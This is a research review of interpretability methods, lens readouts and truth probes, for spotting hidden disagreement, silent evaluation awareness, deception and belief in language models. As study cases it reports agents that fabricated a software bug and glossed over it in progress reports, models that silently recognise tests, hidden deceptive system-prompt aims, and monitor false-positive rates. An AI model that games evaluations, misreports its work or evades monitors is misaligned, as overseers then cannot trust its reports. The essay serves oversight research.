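Asking the model is an unreliable substitute for a lens readout. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a result from the UK AI Security Institute on whether Claude models notice that someone is testing them. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. The order reversed for spontaneous mentions of the test, which Opus 4.6 made in 2.3% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 11.0%.

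The cases with and without a disagreement should also share as much wording as possible. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses 16 pairs of customer records, in which one customer is entitled to a benefit and the other is not, and measures how strongly the J-lens favours "yes" over "no". Comparing the two records under the same deceptive framing shows whether the readout follows the facts, while comparing honest and deceptive framings of the same record shows how the framing affects it.

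Even with careful controls, the text may reveal the answer. The forum post *Probing is not enough* describes a probe trained to detect whether a model believed that someone was monitoring it. The probe had an AUC of 1.00. Deleting a single tag from the prompt reduced this to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length made little difference, so the probe had learned to detect the tag. A text-only baseline, such as a classifier that counts words in the transcript, shows how much of a detector's success requires access to the model's internals.

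Choosing the words and layers after seeing the results also inflates the AUC. If someone tries 22 independent scores, all of them useless, on 50 cases with a disagreement and 50 without, the best of the 22 will have an AUC of about 0.61 on average.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) chooses six words in advance to detect prompt injections ("fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison"), along with a longer list and random tokens as controls. But its final score comes from a classifier trained on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts and validated on another 170. A high AUC would show that the readouts contain usable information, but not that a person would notice the attack from the top ten words. The classifier also uses readouts from the first 20 tokens of the response, so it may partly detect how the model reacts to the injection.

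### Detecting the topic instead of the disagreement

An August 2026 pilot experiment, posted on a forum, shows how much the choice of controls matters. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that follows Chinese political guidelines on some questions. They wrote 95 prompts likely to trigger these guidelines and paired each with a harmless one of the same form, for example pairing "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?" with "Is Iceland a sovereign, independent country?" Their score was how strongly a relevant word appeared in the readout when the model's answer did not make the corresponding statement.

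When the relevant words were proper nouns, the J-lens separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the logit lens. With all types of words pooled, the J-lens's AUC fell to 0.55.

They then tried questions about China unrelated to the guidelines, which produced 89% of the original signal. Against harmless controls, the AUCs for "Taiwan", "Hong" and "Kong" were 0.513, 0.581 and 0.446, all fairly close to chance. The high AUC therefore came mostly from the topic. A readout of "Taiwan" also doesn't show whether the model represents Taiwan as a province or as a country.

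In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 17,439 answers that followed the guidelines. They expected the score to fall as the model adopted the official position, if the score measured a conflict between the model's internal representations and its output. The share of compliant answers rose from 68% to 93.5%, but the score also rose, to 130% of its original level. The score for words unrelated to the guidelines rose to 115%, so about half of the increase was not specific to the topic.

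This result is harder to interpret than the first. The training may have taught the model to produce the compliant sentences without changing anything else, in which case a conflict could remain. It may also have changed the network enough to make the lens less accurate, or made the model represent the topic more strongly. The pilot covered one model and one broad topic, with a single training run per condition and words chosen in advance, and cost about $14 in computing. It is too small to establish how the J-lens performs in general. But its results on harmless questions about China are a serious problem for any similar test that doesn't include such a comparison.

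### Hints that the model silently follows

A commenter on the same forum tested the J-lens with better labels, using the checks from *Probing is not enough*. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions it could not reliably solve, such as counting or adding digits, and each prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong option. The model sometimes followed the hint and sometimes answered correctly. The commenter discarded every case where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Since every prompt contained a hint, a detector could not succeed just by detecting the hint.

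The commenter chose the words to look for on two ways of phrasing the hint and tested them on 282 cases with three other phrasings:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| J-lens, new phrasings of the hint | 0.746 |
| Word-count baseline on the transcript | 0.690 |
| J-lens, same questions without the hint | 0.591 |
| J-lens, after removing the written reasoning | 0.620 |
| J-lens, after removing random text of the same length | 0.59 |

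The lens's AUC was 0.056 higher than the word count's, which is less than the margin the commenter had set in advance. With 282 cases split evenly, an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference could easily be partly luck.

For the third row, the commenter removed the hint but kept the labels from the versions with it. With no hint to follow, a detector of hint-following should score 0.5. The score was 0.591, with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659, which excludes 0.5. The commenter still describes it as chance and concludes that the lens did not produce the false positives Nanda had expected. Some of the signal probably comes from the questions themselves. For example, the model may be more likely to follow a hint on a harder question, and the readout may reflect the difficulty.

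These numbers come from forum comments about one small model and one kind of hidden influence. The commenter published the code and registered the tests in advance, which makes the result easier to check than most forum results, but someone else still needs to replicate it.

### A model that marks its own recognition

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trains Qwen3.5-27B to write the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, so the symbol's presence or absence labels each response. The researchers first trained the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about fictional models that behave this way. Further training then suppressed any mention of tests or the symbol in the model's reasoning.

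They computed the J-lens on the original model, so it could not have learned what § meant, and took readouts before the symbol appeared. They tried 22 scores based on words about testing, words about real use and control words. The scores were averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance. They also tried ten linear probes and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the methods detected the symbol reliably, although the tests contained rather obvious clues.

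This is evidence against using the J-lens as a detector, but the label also has errors. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the model wrote § in only 6.3% of cases even when the system prompt stated that it was in an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the same statement raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. If the model registers the statement in both settings, § misses most cases on AgentHarm, and even a lens that detected recognition correctly would score poorly there.

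The symbol's frequency also varies between datasets. When the system prompt only identified the model as one of the fictional ones, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. A detector tested on a mixture of the two could score well by recognizing exam questions, which is the same problem as with the questions about China.

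### Reading a falsehood

If lens readouts can detect a model's disagreement with forced text, they should at least respond when the model processes a false statement. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how often words related to falsity appear in J-lens readouts. In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. A version trained to accept facts stated in the prompt treated a false one much like a true one.

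In part of this experiment, the researchers had the original model read text written by the trained version, because the original would not write as if the false fact were true. This forced text was off-policy for the original model but not for the trained one, which could by itself cause a difference in the readouts. However, the results were similar when the researchers took readouts only from the prompt, which neither model had written. The experiment compares averages, so it does not provide an error rate for single cases.

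Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, look for the true answer itself. They tested Minerva-7B, an Italian model, on 25 facts, phrasing a falsehood about each in five ways. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed it and asked about something else, but for only one to four when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth.

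Davide and Collovà counted the true answer as suppressed if it was among the J-lens's top-ranked words in the workspace layers. This criterion is generous because a question about a country may bring the name of its capital into the readout whatever the prompt claims. The model may also have left the falsehood uncorrected because nobody asked about it.

Removing the direction of the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 such cases, while removing a random direction restored none. This shows that the false word's direction helps produce the error, but the model may have worked out the true answer only after the removal, so the result does not confirm that the answer was already present.

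They also trained a linear probe that distinguished true from false with 77% accuracy at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers, so the model apparently did not rely on that direction to choose its answer.

### Disagreement between layers as a signal

The detectors above look for particular words. Another approach uses the disagreement between layers, which requires no word list. DoLa, a method for making models more factual, compares the final output $q_L$ with the logit-lens readout $q_P$ of whichever earlier layer differs from it most. It then favours tokens whose probability has grown the most between the two:

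$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

This assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. Halawi and colleagues found the opposite for prompts containing false examples, where intermediate layers were more accurate than the last one.

The original DoLa paper tested the method only on the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy at picking the single correct answer rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same for five models and fell for three, including a drop from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B. These results use the best settings found for each model, so ordinary use would probably do worse.

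In the models whose layers Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers were both low in the early layers and started to rise at the same layer, so earlier readouts contained little that could separate them. In Gemma 2 9B, unlike in the other models, the logit lens already gave its top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. A rule about which layer to trust, or how much disagreement is suspicious, has to be tested again on each model.

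A classifier trained separately for each model does better. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, predicted whether a model's answer was correct from its logit-lens readouts. For every layer, the classifier received the entropy of the readout and several measures of how highly it ranked the token the model eventually wrote. The baseline in this table always predicts whichever outcome, correct or incorrect, is more common:

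| Model | Baseline accuracy, TriviaQA | Classifier accuracy, TriviaQA | AUC, TriviaQA | AUC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.2% | 0.790 | 0.798 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 77.9% | 0.847 | 0.771 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 77.6% | 0.835 | 0.767 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 77.4% | 0.747 | 0.843 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 75.1% | 0.826 | 0.939 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 72.9% | 0.812 | 0.711 |

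TriviaQA consists of open trivia questions. A tuned lens was available only for the three Llama models, where it performed about as well as the logit lens.

Much of this success probably comes from detecting uncertainty. The most important features were the entropy of the final output and the probability it gave to the chosen token, and neither requires a lens. Classifiers that used only the earlier layers had a higher AUC than those that used only the last, so the intermediate readouts contain useful information. But the comparison is uneven because the earlier layers also supplied many more features.

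A wrong answer also differs from a hidden disagreement. A model that has never learned a fact can be wrong at every layer, and a model forced to praise blockbusters may continue confidently while "indie" can still be read from its middle layers. So the classifier would have to be retrained and retested on forced text.

### Raising an alarm or suggesting a hypothesis

For an alarm, the number of false positives matters more than the AUC, because most text a monitor reads will contain no hidden disagreement. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the share of real cases caught at a given false-positive rate is

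$$\text{share caught} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-positive rate})\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 replies contain a hidden disagreement and that the monitor flags 5% of the rest, or 495 replies. With the AUC of 0.746 from the test with hints, it would catch about 24 of the 100, and only one alarm in 22 would be real. Even with an AUC of 0.97, only about one in seven would be.

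The results for lenses do not yet support using them as an alarm for hidden disagreement, even as a first filter followed by a more careful check, because a word count on the transcript might catch nearly as much with less compute. According to *Probing is not enough*, OpenAI uses classifiers on internal activations as a first filter in some GPT-5.6 models. The classifiers pause the output, and a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. But these classifiers are not lenses, and they look for harmful content, for which labels are much easier to get.

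Lenses are better suited to suggesting hypotheses, as Nanda recommends, because a false positive then leads to only one extra experiment. Gurnee and colleagues gave the J-lens to an automated auditing agent, and Nanda found the results promising, although they were much worse for reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. The labels in that test are also uncertain, because they came partly from another interpretability method that Nanda does not fully trust.

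## From internal prediction to belief

Suppose that a lens ranks "indie" first in the middle layers throughout the forced praise for blockbuster games. It is tempting to conclude that the model says one thing and really believes another. That conclusion requires five premises:

1. The word comes from the model's activations, and the lens did not add it.
2. The model uses what the readout shows.
3. The readout stands for a claim, such as "indie games are better", and not just for a word or a topic.
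4. The claim is the model's own stance, and not a forecast of what some text or character will say.
5. The model keeps to the claim in other contexts.

Some of these can hold without the others. If only the first two hold, the model has computed something about indie games that affects its output, but that computation is not a belief.

What would count as one? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, all of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

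- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and it fits together logically across sentences.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

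They are looking for a mechanism inside the network that marks a sentence as true or false. A lens readout is a ranked list of words with no such mark, so a researcher has to infer any claim from the words.

### What the activations contain

A lens applies the same map to every text, so if "indie" ranks higher in one text than in another at the same layer, the difference must come from the activations. This is true even of the tuned lens, which tends to show the output early. Comparing two closely matched texts therefore removes most of the worry that the lens added the word.

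The comparison doesn't show what the difference consists of. For example, a fixed map could turn a difference in style into a higher score for "indie". Probes have the same problem. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true statements from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When the set also included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected a real feature of the activations other than truth.

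With a lens, the model's own unembedding determines which word goes with a direction. The researcher doesn't choose the word, so a wrong name is less likely. But the J-lens is an average over many texts, so the name may not fit the text being studied.

### What the model uses

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If someone shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the model was using that representation as a belief.

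Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs was a test of this kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes a case where unspoken words affect a model's behavior over a whole reply. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its task and asked for them. They gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one by editing the code. The model had to write a brief progress report without being asked to reflect.

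A grader scored the reports from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the J-lens readouts from before the report began. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. On a second test, in which a system prompt gave the model a hidden deceptive aim, removing the directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement.

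So a model can use words that appear in a readout even if it never writes them. But the word "honestly" makes no claim that could be true or false, and a representation's effect on the output doesn't reveal what it means to the model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a liar as much as they help an honest speaker, although the two will say different things. A belief's effect on the output depends on the goals it serves, and nobody has a full account of how a language model combines beliefs and goals.

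For a forced preference, one could swap "indie" and "blockbuster" in the middle layers and see which game the model later recommends. The experiment that found "BUT" after forced choices only read the vectors, so it did not test this premise.

### A word without a claim

A readout can differ from the text without reflecting a conflicting belief. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to copy the sentence about the crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the J-lens readout partway through "crookedly". The word reflected the side task rather than a belief about the painting. Some layers also showed "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking", which describe the side task in general terms.

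Gurnee and colleagues also had the model work out 3² − 2 while it copied the same sentence. The readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven", with "answer" and "equals" nearby. This is closer to a claim, because "seven" answers a definite question. But a reader can infer "3² − 2 = 7" from these words only by knowing the instruction.

Across many such trials, the target almost never topped the readout when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It did so more often when the prompt told the model to ignore it, and much more often still when the prompt told the model to focus on it. This matters for forced text because a passage praising blockbusters may well mention indie games to dismiss them.

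This kind of control does not require a large or sophisticated model. Lindsey had earlier asked Claude models to think, or not to think, about a word while writing an unrelated sentence. A replication tested 14 open-weight models from three families, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. It forced the sentence into each model's turn and measured how closely the activations matched a vector for the word. When asked to think about the word, every model had activations that matched it more closely than they matched unrelated words. When the models were asked not to, the match was weaker and often close to the level for unrelated words.

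The gap showed no clear trend with model size. It appeared even in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the replicators suspect a simple mechanism. The instruction may mark the coming sentence as worth attending to, so that information about the word flows into it without the model monitoring its own thoughts. The replicators did not use the J-lens, so they replicated the control but not the readout of "orange". Still, their result makes it hard to treat a word that appears in the activations but not in the text as a sign of anything like a private opinion.

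An internal word can even help a model complete a false claim. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then forced it to begin its answer by claiming to have detected one. Its most likely next word was "elephant", though they had implanted nothing. "Elephant" was already near the top of the J-lens readout while the model was reading the prompt. When they added the direction for "lightning" at the user's message, the model reported lightning instead, and only at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. In both cases, the internal word was compatible with the forced text, and the model used it to continue that text.

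Coherence offers a way to tell a claim from a word. A representation of the claim "the cup is to the right of the dog" should give the same result for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite result for the negation. If it comes in degrees, the degrees should behave like probabilities:

$$p(X) + p(\text{not } X) = 1$$

For the video games, researchers could end the forced passage with either "of the two, the better games are" or "of the two, the worse games are". If the middle layers represent the claim that indie games are better, their readout should rank "indie" above "blockbuster" after the first ending and below it after the second. If "indie" ranks higher both times, the readout probably reflects only a topic.

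The network may well represent such relations in a form the lens can't show. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Bogdan and Lindsey found that models store a person's traits differently depending on whether the text is currently discussing that person or mentioned them earlier. The lens's list of words loses this structure, so the premise can be true of the network even where the readout doesn't support it.

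### Predicting a liar

Suppose a base model reads a story in which Tom breaks a vase. His mother asks who did it, and Tom answers, "It was the". The model will probably predict "cat" or "dog". It can predict a plausible lie more easily if it represents who broke the vase and what the mother might accept. A lens could therefore show "Tom" in the middle layers and "cat" in the last layer.

The first three premises might all hold here. "Tom" would come from the activations, the model would use it, and it could belong to a full claim about who broke the vase. But Tom is the one lying, and the model is correctly predicting his next words, partly by using its internal record of what happened. The vase is fictional, so even that record concerns what is true in the story.

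On a deflationary view, everything a language model does is like this. It never asserts anything, and only estimates how a text will continue. If c stands for the possible speakers of the next words, its prediction has the form

$$p(\text{next word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{text}) \; p(\text{next word} \mid c, \text{text})$$

The formula has terms for who may be speaking and what each speaker would say, but none for what the model itself believes. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's 2022 version of this point, that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

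They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for finding the truth, yet humans track the truth in many areas because it is useful. A network that has to predict text could likewise benefit from representing what is true. Such a representation would help compute the second factor in the formula whenever the speaker is honest and well informed. Whether a given model has one is an empirical question, and they accept that it may not.

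The reply works for facts, because many different speakers state the same facts, but it works less well for preferences. Some speakers like indie games and others don't, so no truth about the games would help to predict speakers in general. How the assistant tends to choose does help to predict the assistant, but that is again information about a speaker. The deflationary reading of "indie" is therefore a serious alternative in the video game example. The network may have computed what the assistant would normally say here, and nothing about which games are better.

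### The assistant's standpoint

Unlike a base model reading about Tom, a post-trained model writes nearly everything as the same speaker, the assistant. Gurnee and colleagues argue that post-training gives this speaker a privileged place. They found no sign that the base model's workspace favours any one point of view, but the post-trained model's readouts contained the assistant's reactions even at the user's words.

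Two earlier studies that they cite suggest that the assistant's standpoint is not privileged. Lu and colleagues found that models represent the assistant with much the same mechanisms as human and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or the assistant. These findings are still compatible with a privileged standpoint, because a model could use one set of directions for everybody's reactions and, by default, use it to represent the assistant's.

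If that is what post-training does, the distinction between a forecast and a stance becomes less sharp. "Tom will blame the cat" is a forecast about someone else, whereas "The assistant will choose indie games" describes a choice that the same network then makes, in conversation after conversation. Such a stable disposition could reasonably be called a preference. Calling it a belief that indie games are better requires more, since one can regularly choose something without having a view about its quality.

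A privileged standpoint also doesn't establish whose reaction a particular readout contains. "BUT" could be the assistant's objection to a choice, or a prediction that a reader of the passage would object. A post-trained model still has to represent users, characters and authors, and the lens uses the same vocabulary for all of them.

### A model in a role

When a system prompt asks a model to play someone, we should distinguish the character's attitudes from the player's. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) illustrates this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. The Queen is intolerant and snaps at a bard whenever he speaks out of turn. Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and have a good time, and her beliefs about the Queen guide how she plays her. If one could read single words from Roberta's mind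 during the game, some would express the Queen's attitudes and others Roberta's own.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a role changes what a model internally treats as true. They used ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. For each one, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

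They read the models with truth probes, not lenses. They trained each probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and placed its scores on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

They induced the roles with system prompts, lists of biographical facts and two kinds of training. One trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. The other, Open Character Training, taught the model to follow a written description of the character's outlook and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

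They also ran two behavioural tests that involve forced text. In one, they forced the model to state a false claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift of the false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
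|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first kind of training made the model take on the character's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about details such as its name and birthplace. But it barely changed the probe scores, and the model usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. System prompts and biographical facts also had little effect on the probe scores. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true.

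The last row of the table is not directly comparable with the other two. The shift of 0.28 covers only claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the two percentages cover all 13 categories of claims the researchers used for the misaligned models. The model that had learned to answer in character defended only 65% of the true statements its character would have accepted, so some of its retreats may come from a general tendency to give in. But when its character would have rejected a falsehood, the model defended it only 0.5% of the time, so the role did affect which claims it defended.

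The probes show a similarly small effect. Under every method, the falsehoods that a character would have believed gained relative to those the character would have rejected. The outdated beliefs also scored oddly high before training. They averaged 0.43 after training on answers in the character's voice, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 in the unmodified model, well above ordinary falsehoods. Claims like the one about the aether sound plausible and appear in respectable old books, and the researchers accept that their probes may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

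If forcing a passage in praise of blockbusters works like assigning a role, these results suggest that the model's underlying representation would persist. But the results concern factual claims, and nobody knows whether a model stores preferences just as separately from what it is currently saying.

### Belief in other contexts

A model's belief should affect more than the sentence in which someone finds it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures this as belief depth, the extent to which a model applies a claim in related tasks, maintains it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge.

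The researchers tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was to use a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible. Another was to train the model on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the fact as true. To test how widely the model applied a fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. To test how well the fact held up when challenged, they told the model it might have learned something false, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

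With either method, the model applied most of the false facts in related tasks. Under pressure, it tended to abandon the facts from the system prompt but mostly kept those from the documents, unless they contradicted basic knowledge.

Standard truth probes mostly classified the prompted falsehoods as true and the corresponding real facts as false. The probe results alone would suggest that the prompt had changed the model's beliefs, but the behavioural tests showed that the change was shallow. A probe or lens readout from a single context can therefore look exactly like a belief even when it reflects a claim that the model abandons when questioned.

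This seems to conflict with the small effect of system prompts in the role-play study. The results may differ because the prompts had different purposes. A text arguing that bakers use 450°F is about the world, while "you are Darwin" is about who is speaking. A model that distinguishes the two should change its representation of the facts more in response to the text about baking. The two studies also used different kinds of statements and read different layers, so this explanation needs a direct test.

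Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter set of probes to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, including most of those from documents. But a model can represent a falsehood differently from real knowledge without disbelieving it. The researchers analysed one of these probes and found that it responded partly to how "normal" a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text does. Likewise, a lens readout can differ between forced text and the model's own text without the model disagreeing with the forced text.

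Models treated some implanted facts inconsistently. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find what was false in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law. There may be no single answer to what this model believes about gravity. People can be inconsistent in similar ways, so inconsistency doesn't rule out belief, but it does make "the model really believes X" the wrong description.

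A readout may also omit something the model still uses, as it did with line lengths. Gurnee and colleagues found the same with verb tense. "Past" appeared in the J-lens readout when they asked the model when the events of a passage took place, but not when they asked only for the next word. So if "indie" disappears from the readout in some context, the model may still have the preference in a form the task doesn't require it to put into words.

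### Why outputs and probes disagree

When an internal measurement favours the truth but the output is false, the model seems to have a true belief that its output contradicts. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such cases in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two very old models. It compared the probability each model gave to the right answer to a factual question with the output of a linear probe on the model's last layer. In the paper's illustration, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that "yes" is wrong.

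They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- In **confabulation**, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- In **heterogeneity**, the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others.
- In what they call **"deception"**, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong.

Only the last resembles a model that knows one thing and says another. They keep the quotation marks because the definition involves no intention to mislead. They think such a disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

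"Deception" was common in only one of their three sets of questions, CREAK, a set of true and false factual assertions. GPT-J's outputs were right 50.4% of the time on CREAK, and the probe was right 71.0% of the time. But guessing would also be right about half the time, and the researchers think that a better prompt would have changed the results considerably. A model that handles the question format badly can give confident wrong answers that aren't deceptive. On the other two sets, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

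They also combined the two sources, weighting them by a number λ that they chose on separate questions:

$$p_{\text{combined}} = \lambda \, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{output}}$$

In four of six cases, the combination of probe and output was more accurate than the probe alone. At least in these models, then, the output contained correct information that the probe missed, and was not just a distorted version of knowledge the probe fully captured. We therefore can't assume that the internal measurement is the model's real view.

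A lens readout and a forced passage can disagree in the same ways. If the middle layers give "indie" 30% and "blockbuster" 25%, neither is strongly favoured, and forcing the model to praise blockbusters overrides very little. The disagreement matches the "deception" case only if the readout strongly favours "indie" and the final output strongly favours "blockbuster". A researcher who reports only that "indie" ranked first would miss this difference.

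### A forced preference and the standards for belief

The standards for belief were made with facts in mind, and Slocum and colleagues mention values as something their tests don't cover. They can still be turned into tests for the claim that a model forced to praise blockbusters believes indie games are better:

| Standard | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout matches the choice the model makes when nobody forces it |
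| Coherence | "Indie" leads for "better" and "blockbuster" for "worse", in any wording |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for preferences about games, food and ethics |
| Use | Exchanging the two words in the middle layers changes what the model later recommends |
| Generality | The model picks an indie game in a related task, such as choosing a present |
| Robustness | The model returns to indie games after the passage and defends them when challenged |

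Accuracy is the criterion that fits worst, because Herrmann and Levinstein restrict it to settled questions, and which games are better is not a settled question. The substitute in the table compares the readout with the model's ordinary behaviour, so it can show that the two agree but not that either is true. "BUT" meets a weak version of this substitute at best, because the evidence for "BUT" is an average over many choices.

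There is good evidence that the model's outputs are coherent, since Wang and colleagues used only preferences that stayed the same under every rewording of a question. This doesn't show whether the middle layers are equally consistent while the model is continuing a forced passage. The test with "better" and "worse" would address that question directly.

The results on robustness are mixed. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 an invented earlier reply arguing against its preference, it returned to its own choice in the next turn only about a third of the time, which makes the preference shallow by the measure of belief depth. But it resisted prefilled reasoning much more often on questions about ethics or its own goals than on everyday ones. So "the model really believes X" may be a fair description of some of its values but not of its taste in games.

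A model may also stick to the invented reply just for consistency, because people rarely reverse themselves in a conversation without a reason. Asking again in a separate conversation would remove this reason to stick to the reply. But it would also remove the forced words, so the answer would show only that the model still has its usual preference when no forced reply contradicts it.
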